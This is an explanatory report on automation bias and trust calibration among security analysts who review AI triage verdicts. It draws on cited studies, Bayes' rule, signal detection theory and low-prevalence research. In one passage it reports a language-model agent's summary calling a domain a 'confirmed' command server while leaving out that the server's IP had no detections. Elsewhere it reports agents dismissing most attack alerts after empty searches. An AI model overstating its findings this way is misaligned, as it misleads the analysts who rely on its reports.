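# Automation bias and trust calibration among security analysts who use AI

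## Alerts, verdicts and what it means to rely on them

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Psychologists studied it in simulated cockpits well before it became a concern in computer security. The analysts at risk work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, reviews alerts and responds to attacks. Increasingly, an AI system labels an alert malicious or benign before an analyst opens it, and the analyst has to decide how much weight to give that verdict. Trust calibration means relying on verdicts that are likely to be correct and doubting the ones that aren't. Analysts can fail at this by accepting a wrong verdict or by dismissing a correct one, and either mistake can leave an intruder in the network.

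### One alert, handled by hand

Every alert starts with a detection rule, a pattern written in advance, such as a run of failed logins or traffic to a server with a bad history. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when a record matches a rule. Most matches are harmless. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, attribute this partly to rules that engineers tune for broad coverage. They call an alert a "benign trigger" when the rule has correctly matched its pattern but the activity is legitimate. The alert alone doesn't show whether the activity is legitimate, so someone has to check the local context. This first check is called triage, and it ends when the analyst closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for investigation.

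*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes the work first-hand, because researchers on the project served as entry-level analysts in a university SOC, where the first-line (tier-1) analysts are students. The students claim a ticket from the queue, read its metadata (addresses, timestamps, event type), look up what they can about the machines and domains involved, record their findings, and reach a verdict.

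A ticket from 19 November 2025 shows why investigating an alert takes a while. It recorded an encrypted connection to an outside server and a match with the signature of a backdoor named SteamCleanup. If the match was correct, a machine inside the network was receiving commands from an attacker, but the ticket didn't identify the machine. Finding it takes five lookups in different places. The analyst pulls the network logs, then checks the domain's reputation on VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many antivirus engines. A second log system gives the internal address behind the connection, another set of records links that address to a device, and the organisation's directory gives the device's owner. Each lookup is easy, but the tools aren't connected to one another. Investigating the study's eight tickets by hand took the researchers between 9 and 18 minutes each.

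An escalated alert goes to a tier-2 analyst, who has wider access, knows more about the network and can still undo a mistake. A closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, so if it was a real attack, the attack continues.

### The same alert with a language-model agent

Banstola and colleagues built an agent to investigate tickets. A language model reads the ticket and queries one tool at a time, using the results to choose the next, until it has enough information to write a report. On the SteamCleanup ticket, it made the same five lookups, concluded that the machine was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

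The analyst now opens a finished report containing a verdict, its rationale, the evidence and some recommended actions. An analyst who disagrees can send the agent back with further instructions. Banstola and colleagues list no confidence score among the report's parts. If the report included one, as in "malicious, 90%", the analyst could react to the label, the number and the written rationale without ever looking at a log.

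In this ticket, 17 of 95 engines on VirusTotal flagged the domain, and none flagged the server's IP address. The agent's summary called the domain a "confirmed" command server. That conclusion may well be right, and the paper presents the case as a success, but an analyst who stops at the summary won't learn that the IP address had no detections. That result is in the attached query results.

Speed is the usual argument for such agents. Two researchers worked through the eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, alternating the order, and they report a saving of about 40%. Their timings add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, which is nearer 36%. The agent cut the time by 56% on tickets where the manual pass came first, but by only 4% where the agent came first, because the person doing the manual pass already knew the case. None of the SOC's regular analysts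 took part. A shorter time could also mean either that someone checked the evidence quickly or that they didn't check it.

How often such verdicts are wrong depends heavily on the agent's design. Tsegai and colleagues gave five common agent designs the same 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack-related alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. In those investigations, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack-related alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. The team's own design, in which one agent challenges each proposed decision and another rules on the challenge, missed 3.1% but sent more alerts to people (18.4%, against 8.5–14.0% for the others).

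Those percentages probably don't carry over to a working SOC. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, far more than in a real queue, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The study also involved no human review. It does show that fluent, tool-using agents can produce a great many false-benign verdicts, in which the AI calls a real attack benign. The opposite mistake is a false-malicious verdict, in which the AI calls harmless activity an attack. An analyst who accepts one wastes effort or disrupts somebody's work.

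The number of SOCs using such agents daily by late 2026 is uncertain. The available figures mostly describe the workload that makes agents attractive. In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) says that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. He cites the SANS 2025 SOC Survey, an industry survey, as finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace. SANS, which sells training to security staff, also published the paper, whose stated question is whether SOCs that refuse AI can survive. The survey is decent evidence of pressure to adopt agents, but it doesn't measure adoption.

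### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The terms for how analysts respond to verdicts come from older research on pilots and plant operators. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that misuse typically leads to monitoring failures and decision biases. The monitoring failures are usually called complacency, where someone stops watching the automation closely enough to notice it failing. The decision biases are called automation bias, and an analyst can show both complacency and automation bias in one shift.

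*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each main failure, relying on automation too much and relying on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Their larger contribution was to separate trust from reliance, which earlier writers had often treated as the same thing. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Beliefs about the tool shape the attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, but whether the person acts on that intention also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. An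 analyst who thinks poorly of an agent may accept its verdicts anyway because forty tickets are waiting, and one who thinks highly of it may redo every lookup because the SOC's procedure requires it. A questionnaire about trust would give the wrong idea of how much either analyst relies on the agent.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it corresponds to what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. They add two refinements that matter for SOCs. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability: with poor resolution, a tool can get much worse and trust barely moves. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions. Take an agent that is excellent on phishing emails and poor on web-server alerts. An analyst with one middling level of trust for everything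 trusts it too little on the emails and too much on the servers, although on average the level may be about right. (Engineers also speak of confidence calibration, which is a property of the model: verdicts that it gives 90% confidence turn out right 90% of the time. A model can have that property while its users trust it far too much.)

### Two kinds of error, and how to name them

An experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* shows the gap between trust and reliance. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, watching gauges and a map while they tracked a moving target. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and said the other instruments were always accurate.

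The aid failed to flag 6 of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Overlooking a problem because the automation didn't flag it is called an omission error. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none. These are commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it against other evidence, or despite that evidence.

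The students followed most of the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it, so taking it away would have made their results worse. The students worked on a simulation of only some of a pilot's tasks, and an analyst with years of experience may behave differently.

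The terms "omission error" and "commission error" need some care in a SOC. In the cockpit studies, a missed problem usually meant that the aid had stayed silent, so a miss and an omission error were nearly the same thing. In AI-assisted triage, the alert is already on the screen and the AI has labeled it benign. If that verdict is wrong and the analyst accepts it, the analyst commits a commission error and misses an attack. If the SOC lets the AI close alerts it labels benign without human review, the analyst gets no recommendation to follow, and the miss is an omission error again. It is clearer to name an error by the verdict the analyst accepted, either false-benign or false-malicious, because this shows both the cause and the consequence.

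### How the ideas reached SOC research

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), of the University of Tulsa, did much to bring these concepts into the study of SOCs. For *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, they screened 599 articles from four databases and reviewed 48. They warn that analysts can become over-reliant on a tool and stop looking for information that would confirm or contradict it, which is the same definition used for pilots in the cockpit. They say no earlier review had examined the human side of SOC automation in terms of bias, complacency and trust.

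The review ends with a list of requirements for tools. Analysts should know how accurate a tool has been in the past, and each recommendation should come with its own confidence level. These two requirements are easy to confuse, but analysts need the track record to judge how much the confidence level is worth. Tools should also justify their recommendations and show the options they rejected. *Humans and Automation*, a companion review, uses Lee and See's terms to describe the aim, which is for analysts to make full use of tools that perform well and be wary of inconsistent ones. A third paper by the same pair, *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, adds that SOCs should appraise the automation's performance and train analysts on it.

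These recommendations are all sensible, but most are advice rather than tested findings. A scoping review surveys what others have written, so it can't show that seeing a confidence level helps an analyst judge when to rely on the tool. There are still few experiments on working analysts, and vendors, including Microsoft, ran several of them.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*. The respondents favoured either fully human or fully automated handling and showed little interest in anything in between, which is where reviewing an AI's verdicts falls. This suggests that many would review verdicts without much enthusiasm, but the survey recorded only preferences, so it doesn't show how analysts behave when given a verdict.

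### Four outcomes and two rates

For any single verdict, the AI is right or wrong and the analyst accepts or rejects it.

| | Analyst accepts the verdict | Analyst rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: a real attack gets closed, or a harmless alert gets escalated |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: an attack gets closed (false-benign verdict), or harmless activity gets treated as an attack (false-malicious verdict) | Correct decision: the analyst catches the error |

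In two of the cells, the analyst misses an attack, either by believing a false benign verdict or by dismissing a correct malicious one. Telling analysts to be more sceptical of all verdicts may therefore reduce the first kind of miss but increase the second.

Each kind of error has its own rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong verdicts accepted ÷ all wrong verdicts

under-reliance rate = right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts

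Reliance is well calibrated when analysts rarely accept wrong verdicts and rarely reject correct ones, so that acceptance rises and falls with the chance that the verdict is right. Managers more often have the agreement rate, which is the share of all verdicts that analysts accept. It is easy to collect because nobody needs to know which verdicts were right, but for the same reason it reveals very little about calibration.

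Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts, 90 right and 10 wrong, and two analysts each review all of them. The first accepts the 90 right verdicts and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The second accepts all 10 wrong verdicts and 80 of the right ones, and rejects the other 10 right ones. Both agree with the AI 90% of the time, but the first analyst's over-reliance and under-reliance rates are both zero, while the second has an over-reliance rate of 100% (10 out of 10) and an under-reliance rate of 11% (10 out of 90).

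The general relation shows why. Write *a* for the share of verdicts that are right, *O* for the over-reliance rate and *U* for the under-reliance rate. Then

agreement rate = *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)*O*

One equation can't determine two unknowns. The problem gets worse as the AI improves, because *O* affects agreement only in proportion to the AI's error rate. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the analyst never rejects a correct verdict, agreement is 99% when the analyst catches every error and 100% when the analyst catches none, a difference of one percentage point.

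Real attacks are rare, so false-malicious verdicts can easily outnumber false-benign ones. When they do, an over-reliance rate that pools the two will mostly describe the less dangerous mistake. It makes sense to compute both rates separately for benign and malicious verdicts, but this requires knowing whether each alert was a real attack. A SOC usually doesn't know this for alerts that were closed and never reopened.

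The rates also describe results without identifying their causes. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for this reason. They argue that it can reflect a misunderstanding of why people err with computer support, and so lead to remedies that don't work. Organisations tend to respond with training or a change of procedure, which address only some of the causes. The objection is fair. An analyst who accepts eight of ten wrong verdicts may trust the agent too much, or may have two minutes per ticket and a report that leaves the contrary evidence in an attachment. Training in scepticism would do little in the second case.

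## What the rarity of attacks does to every verdict

How sceptical an analyst should be of a verdict depends partly on the AI's error rates and partly on the share of alerts that are real attacks, called the prevalence or base rate. Prevalence appears to be very low in most SOCs. As a result, most malicious verdicts are wrong, while nearly all benign verdicts are right, even from an AI that regularly misses attacks.

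### Bayes' rule for an alert

Suppose a queue holds *N* alerts and a share *p* of them are attacks. The AI flags a share *H* of the attacks (its detection rate) and a share *F* of the harmless alerts (its false alarm rate). It therefore flags *pHN* attacks and (1 − *p*)*FN* harmless alerts. Dividing the flagged attacks by everything the AI flagged gives the chance that a flagged alert is an attack:

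P(attack | flagged) = *pH* ÷ (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

This is Bayes' rule, and engineers call the result precision. The same counting gives the chance that an alert is harmless when the AI calls it benign:

P(harmless | called benign) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) ÷ ((1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *H*))

When attacks are very rare, precision depends mostly on how the false alarm rate *F* compares with the prevalence *p*. If *F* is ten times *p*, precision is about 9% even for an AI that catches every attack.

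Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the rule to the intrusion detectors of his day. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that logs 1,000,000 records a day, and assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. A given record therefore has a 20 in 1,000,000 chance, or 0.002%, of belonging to an intrusion.

He then asked how good a detector would have to be, and found that its false alarm rate matters much more than its detection rate. If it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that figure falls to 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and he wrote that by then no one would care when an alarm went off.

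Several of the detectors whose test results Axelsson collected had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed. Those products are long gone, and he admitted that his base rates were subjective. But the argument depends little on either the products or his base rates, because it holds for any detector whose false alarm rate is well above the prevalence of attacks.

Axelsson also found that the absence of an alarm gave "no cause for concern". When a detector raises no alarm, it is almost always right, whatever its detection rate. On his figures, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of records correctly.

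The phrase "false alarm rate" has two meanings. Axelsson uses it for the share of harmless items that set off an alarm, while *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) uses it for the share of alarms that are false. Axelsson's best detector has a false alarm rate of 0.001% in the first sense and about 33% in the second. This report uses Axelsson's meaning from here on.

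### How many alerts are harmless

*99% False Positives*, a University of Oxford study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), probably has the best-known figure in its title. The study surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false at a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Survey respondents' estimates varied widely. One reported a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

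The interviews are useful for clarifying what people mean by "false positive". Participants distinguished false alarms, which have no security-related event behind them, from benign triggers, which are correct matches on legitimate activity. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java is right every time, but many companies knowingly run outdated Java, so the rule produces many alerts that nobody acts on. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers account for most of the 99%. That conclusion rests on the impressions of practitioners recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and five of the seven SOCs were in the UK.

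The distinction matters for AI verdicts because better detection logic can remove false alarms, but recognizing a benign trigger takes local knowledge that the AI may not have. In an example from one interview, analysts spent time investigating heavy traffic from a customer to another company before they learned that the customer had just bought it, which they could not have worked out from network logs.

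Some cases are hard to place in either group. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack on databases, because "drop table" is also a database command. The rule matched the text it was written to match, but the manager who told the story called it a poor rule.

For actual counts, the best source is Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, who worked with the SOC of a US supercomputing centre. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

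| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Successful attacks account for about 1 alert in 13,000. If a SOC also counts failed attempts as attacks, prevalence in the same data rises to at least 27%, so a prevalence figure means little without a definition of "attack". The unknown quarter may also contain attacks that the SOC missed. Yang and colleagues warn that this centre, whose network is unusually open to outside researchers, doesn't represent all SOCs.

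Newer figures are less precise. *Unify now or pay later* (2026), a survey by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia, reports that an estimated 46% of alerts were false positives. Microsoft sells security software, and the figure doesn't come from a count of labelled alerts. The other 54% weren't necessarily attacks, since respondents may well have counted benign triggers as true alerts. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives were still the leading operational burden, which shows that the problem persists but not how large it is.

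Reviewers who see only screened alerts face a very different share of true positives from analysts who read raw alerts, even in the same organisation. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company and sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers. The reviewers labelled 34% of these sessions true positives, 17% true but not malicious, and 49% false positives. The most common true positives were exposed credentials, which are a security problem but not necessarily an attack.

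### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

To illustrate the consequences, this section uses a hypothetical queue of 10,000 alerts, 10 of which are attacks. That is a prevalence of 0.1%, about 13 times the rate of successful attacks in the supercomputing data. The time it takes to receive 10,000 alerts varies widely between organisations. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, though it notes that other reports give figures well above 10,000. At 1,000 a day, the queue is ten days of alerts.

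The AI flags 9 of the 10 attacks and 500 of the 9,990 harmless alerts. Its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

| | Attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI says malicious** | 9 | 500 | 509 |
| **AI says benign** | 1 | 9,490 | 9,491 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of the 509 flagged alerts, 9 (1.8%) are attacks. The verdict is very informative, since it raises the chance of an attack about 18-fold from 0.1%, but attacks are so rare that about 98% of flagged alerts are harmless.

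Of the 9,491 alerts that the AI calls benign, one is an attack, about 0.01%. An analyst who accepts every benign verdict without reading the alerts will be right 99.99% of the time. An analyst who reads 100 of these alerts a day will come across a missed attack about once every 95 working days.

It would be easy to take that 99.99% as proof of a very good AI, but most of it comes from the queue. Suppose the AI flags the same 500 harmless alerts but catches fewer attacks:

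| Attacks caught | Flagged alerts that are attacks | Benign verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1.8% | 99.99% |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0% | 99.95% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 99.89% |

An AI that catches no attacks still gives benign verdicts that are right 99.89% of the time. An analyst going by experience with benign verdicts would need months or longer to tell it from the AI that catches nine attacks in ten. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the AI that catches nine in ten is right about 95% of all alerts, while a program that labels everything benign would be right about 99.9%.

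For the same reason, precision measured on a test set may not hold in a real queue. Tsegai and colleagues' multi-agent design had a precision of about 95% on a test set in which 18% of alerts were attacks. If its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same but only 0.1% of alerts were attacks, its precision would be about 8%.

### How much evidence to demand

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is an attack, but an analyst also has to decide whether that chance is high enough to act on. Signal detection theory describes this decision. It assumes the reviewer reduces everything known about an alert to a single strength of evidence, *x*. The strengths of harmless alerts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of attacks follow a bell curve of the same width centred on a higher value. The distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime").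 A reviewer with a *d′* of 0 can't tell attacks from harmless activity, and a higher *d′* means the curves overlap less.

Since the curves overlap, the reviewer needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and says "attack" when *x* exceeds it. Moving the criterion left catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. Moving it right does the opposite. Neither move changes *d′*, which can be recovered from the reviewer's two rates:

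*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* and *F* are the reviewer's own detection and false alarm rates, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

The best place for the criterion follows from comparing expected costs. Saying "attack" is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is an attack, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging with Bayes' rule, the reviewer should say "attack" when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an attack as from harmless activity, where

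β = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

On the bell curves, this puts the criterion at *x* = *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*.

Now give a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 the queue of 10,000 alerts without any AI. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, β is 999 and the reviewer should demand overwhelming evidence. The results change drastically as misses become more expensive:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Share of attacks caught | False alarm rate | False alarms in the queue |
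|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 44% | 1.6% | about 157 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 16% | about 1,590 |

The reviewer is equally capable in all three rows, and only the criterion differs. With the criterion in the top row, the reviewer makes the fewest errors but is nearly useless as a defender. Rewarding analysts for raw accuracy would encourage them to use that criterion.

A *d′* of 2 is plausible. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI incident-response agents, gives a human baseline from operational data, in which tier-2 analysts detect about 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false positives. Those rates correspond to a *d′* of roughly 1.6 to 2.1 and imply quite a lenient criterion. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that criterion would be optimal only if a miss were between 1,200 and 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Perhaps these analysts do consider misses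 that much worse, or perhaps tier-1 triage has already removed most of the harmless alerts, leaving them a queue much richer in attacks.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the cost ratio. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of language-model triage in simulated networks, calls closing an attack "the most expensive error in security", and few people in the field would disagree. But "most expensive" could mean a ratio of 50 or 50,000, and the formula produces very different recommendations for each.

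### What a verdict should do to the criterion

An AI verdict splits the queue into two groups with different prevalences, so a rational reviewer should use a different criterion for each. Suppose a miss is still as bad as 100 false alarms and the reviewer's own *d′* is still 2. For the 509 flagged alerts, the reviewer's criterion is lenient, with β at about 0.56. The reviewer confirms 90% of the attacks in this group and wrongly escalates about 120 of the 500 harmless alerts. For the 9,491 alerts that the AI calls benign, β is about 95. The reviewer wrongly escalates about five of these but has a 10% chance of catching the one attack that the AI missed.

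Together, the AI and the reviewer catch about 8.2 attacks with 125 false alarms, compared with 4.4 attacks and 157 false alarms for the reviewer alone. But the reviewer who achieves this large improvement will accept nine in ten false-benign verdicts, even after reading the evidence, which would look very much like automation bias in a log of decisions.

This makes it hard to diagnose automation bias from misses alone. The analyst here weighed the evidence and found it too weak to overturn a verdict that is nearly always right. To distinguish this from automation bias, an investigator would need to know what the analyst looked at as well as what they decided.

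### The fallacy, low precision and a stricter criterion

People use "base-rate fallacy" for several problems, but strictly it is a mistake in reasoning. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, though most people expect the illness to be almost certain. In the example queue, a flagged alert has a 1.8% chance of being an attack. An analyst who hears that the AI catches 90% of attacks and concludes that the chance is 90% is making the same mistake.

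Low precision comes from the AI and the queue, so it remains even when everyone reasons perfectly. Training can correct an analyst's estimate of precision from 90% to 1.8%, but 500 harmless alerts will still need attention. To raise precision, engineers have to reduce false alarms or remove harmless alerts before they reach the AI. Cutting the 500 to 50 would raise precision to about 15%. In his abstract, Axelsson conflates low precision with the error in estimating it when he attributes the need for a very low false alarm rate to the base-rate fallacy.

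A stricter criterion is a choice about when to act, and it can be the right choice when attacks are rare. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* uses "base-rate fallacy" to mean ignoring the low base rate and acting on every signal, which is costly for an organisation. But an analyst who knows that a flagged alert has a 1.8% chance of being an attack may still be right to investigate it. If a miss costs 100 times as much as an unnecessary investigation, investigating makes sense whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%.

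The remedies also differ. Teaching Bayes' rule to an analyst who has moved the criterion for good reasons won't reduce misses, and might increase them by showing how rare attacks are. To catch more attacks, the SOC would have to change how it weighs misses against false alarms, or raise *d′* by giving the analyst better evidence. Experiments, discussed next, can test whether, when targets are rare, people set their criterion where the formula puts it.

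### Where the model fits alerts badly

The equal-width bell curves are a simplification, since real attacks vary much more. Axelsson noted that some kinds of intrusion are harder to detect than others, so a single yes-or-no model is too simple. In the supercomputing data, alerts worked best when intruders did something conspicuous after breaking in, such as scanning other machines, and worked badly when intruders only stole a few credentials. Network alerts failed to reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and no criterion can help with an attack that never enters the queue.

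Suppose half of all attacks are loud, with a *d′* of 4, and half look exactly like harmless activity, with a *d′* of 0. The average is still 2. At a false alarm rate of 1.6%, the reviewer catches about 49% of attacks, slightly more than the standard model predicts. But relaxing the criterion to a false alarm rate of 16% raises this only to 58%, while the standard model predicts 84%. A SOC that relied on the standard model would accept ten times as many false alarms to catch only about 9 percentage points more of the attacks. Benign triggers similarly distort the curve for harmless activity, because some of it looks just like malware until someone supplies the local context.

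The model also treats alerts as independent of one another, which is badly wrong for attacks. Three attacks produced all 1,114 attack alerts in the supercomputing data, and one of them produced 1,101. In that attack, in November 2021, an intruder entered through a database account that had no password. The break-in raised no alert, but over the next three and a half hours the compromised server set off alerts as it scanned other machines and tried to log in to them. About 6% of the centre's network alerts that day belonged to the attack, while on nearly every other day none did, as far as the SOC knows. The average prevalence of 0.01% is therefore a poor estimate for either kind of day, and an analyst who notices a burst of alerts from one server should raise the estimated probability of an attack for all of them.

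Grouping also changes how much a missed alert matters. Dismissing one of 1,101 alerts makes little difference if somebody acts on another from the same attack. The smallest of the three attacks, in which an insider used the centre's machines to mine cryptocurrency, raised a single alert, and dismissing it would have meant missing the attack. The simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* shows the same grouping on a smaller scale, with 65 true alerts covering only 39 of 73 attacks. The detection rate per alert can therefore differ greatly from the rate per attack, which is the one that matters to the organisation.

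Multiplying the per-alert miss rates also probably understates the chance of missing a whole attack, because an analyst's decisions about its alerts are unlikely to be independent. An analyst who decides that the first alert comes from a harmless scanner will tend to dismiss the rest for the same reason. The third attack raised 12 alerts. If the decisions were independent, a reviewer with a 44% chance of catching each alert would miss all 12 only about once in 1,000 times.

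The calculation for the AI and the reviewer working together has the same weakness, because it assumes that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the AI's. An analyst who goes back to the logs may have nearly independent evidence. One who reads only the AI's summary relies on much of the same evidence as the AI, so whatever misled the AI is likely to mislead the analyst too.

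## Why people miss rare attacks in queues of mostly benign alerts

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a knife in an X-rayed bag. The effect is large and consistent there, but results from security tasks are mixed. Feedback may partly explain the difference, because the effect is strongest when people learn immediately whether each answer was correct, and SOC analysts seldom do.

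### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the founding study of the low-prevalence effect in 2005. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research that followed. Across a range of tasks, miss rates rose from about 10% to 30–40% or more when experimenters made the target rarer and changed nothing else.

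The leading explanation, also from Wolfe's group, involves two thresholds. Observers examine items one at a time, and the identification threshold is how much evidence they need to call an item a target. The quitting threshold is the point at which they stop searching and answer "absent" if they have found no target. When targets are rare, observers demand more evidence before saying "present" and stop searching sooner.

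Both thresholds plausibly have counterparts in triage, though this is an inference from visual search. The SteamCleanup ticket needed five lookups. One analyst might close it after two lookups found nothing alarming. Another might finish all five and decide that detections by 17 of 95 engines were too few to worry about. Mandatory lookups would help only the first analyst.

Detection and false alarm rates don't easily show whether people miss attacks because they stop searching too early or because they need stronger evidence to report one. People who stop early find fewer attacks, but they also come across fewer harmless records that look suspicious, so both rates fall, just as they do when people need stronger evidence. Timing each decision helps separate the two causes, since only stopping early should make people faster.

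Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a low-prevalence condition (1–30%) with one near 50%. Observers' criteria were 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity (*d′*) didn't change reliably. Criteria shifted more when the difference in prevalence was larger, and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. So there is little reason to expect experience alone to protect an analyst from this effect.

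The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. The largest shifts came from small studies, which often means weak results went unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

### Rare hazards on the road

*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) used dashboard camera footage for a replication with less artificial material. Sixteen licensed drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each showed a hazard, such as a braking car or an animal on the road. After each answer, the screen showed whether it was correct. This was still an online experiment, and nobody was driving.

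The drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained hazards, and 39.7% when only 4% did. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, while *d′* stayed about the same (2.31 and 2.53). Early quitting is unlikely to explain the extra misses, because every clip lasted only a third of a second.

The drivers set a stricter criterion at 4% prevalence than at 50%, but the shift was only about 60% as large as the formula recommends. Researchers usually measure the criterion, *c*, from the midpoint between the two bell curves, with higher values being stricter. The best value is then ln(β)/*d′*. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 24 at 4% prevalence and the best *c* is about 1.26. The drivers averaged 0.99. At 50% prevalence, the best *c* is 0, and they averaged 0.24.

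Someone with the same *d′* who cared only about being right as often as possible would have missed about half of the rare hazards, which is more than the drivers missed. By that standard, the drivers were too willing to report hazards. Their misses look like a serious failure only because a missed pedestrian is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss were 24 times as costly, the best *c* would be 0 and the same person would miss only about 10% of hazards. (All of this uses group averages, so it is approximate.)

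Some misses might come from pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit. To test this, Kosovicheva and colleagues let a new group correct each answer before it counted, and that group still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones. In another experiment, people missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1% prevalence. The 1% session contained only five hazards, so a single miss changed a person's rate by 20 percentage points.

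Half of the participants in that last experiment read a warning that people often miss rare events, with an instruction to look out for them, but this made no significant difference. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but the result is still discouraging for any SOC that hopes to solve the problem with an awareness course.

### The part played by feedback

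The effect of rarity on missed road hazards almost disappeared when the screen stopped showing whether each answer was correct. Drivers then missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Drivers had still been told that hazards would be "relatively rare", but this apparently wasn't enough to shift their criterion for reporting a hazard much, at least within half an hour.

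In the pooled data, the criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer than in studies without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that "absent" was right, so people learn to expect "absent" again. Without feedback, people who keep answering "absent" may start to suspect that they are missing targets. In some classification tasks, they then overcorrect and count doubtful items as targets, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

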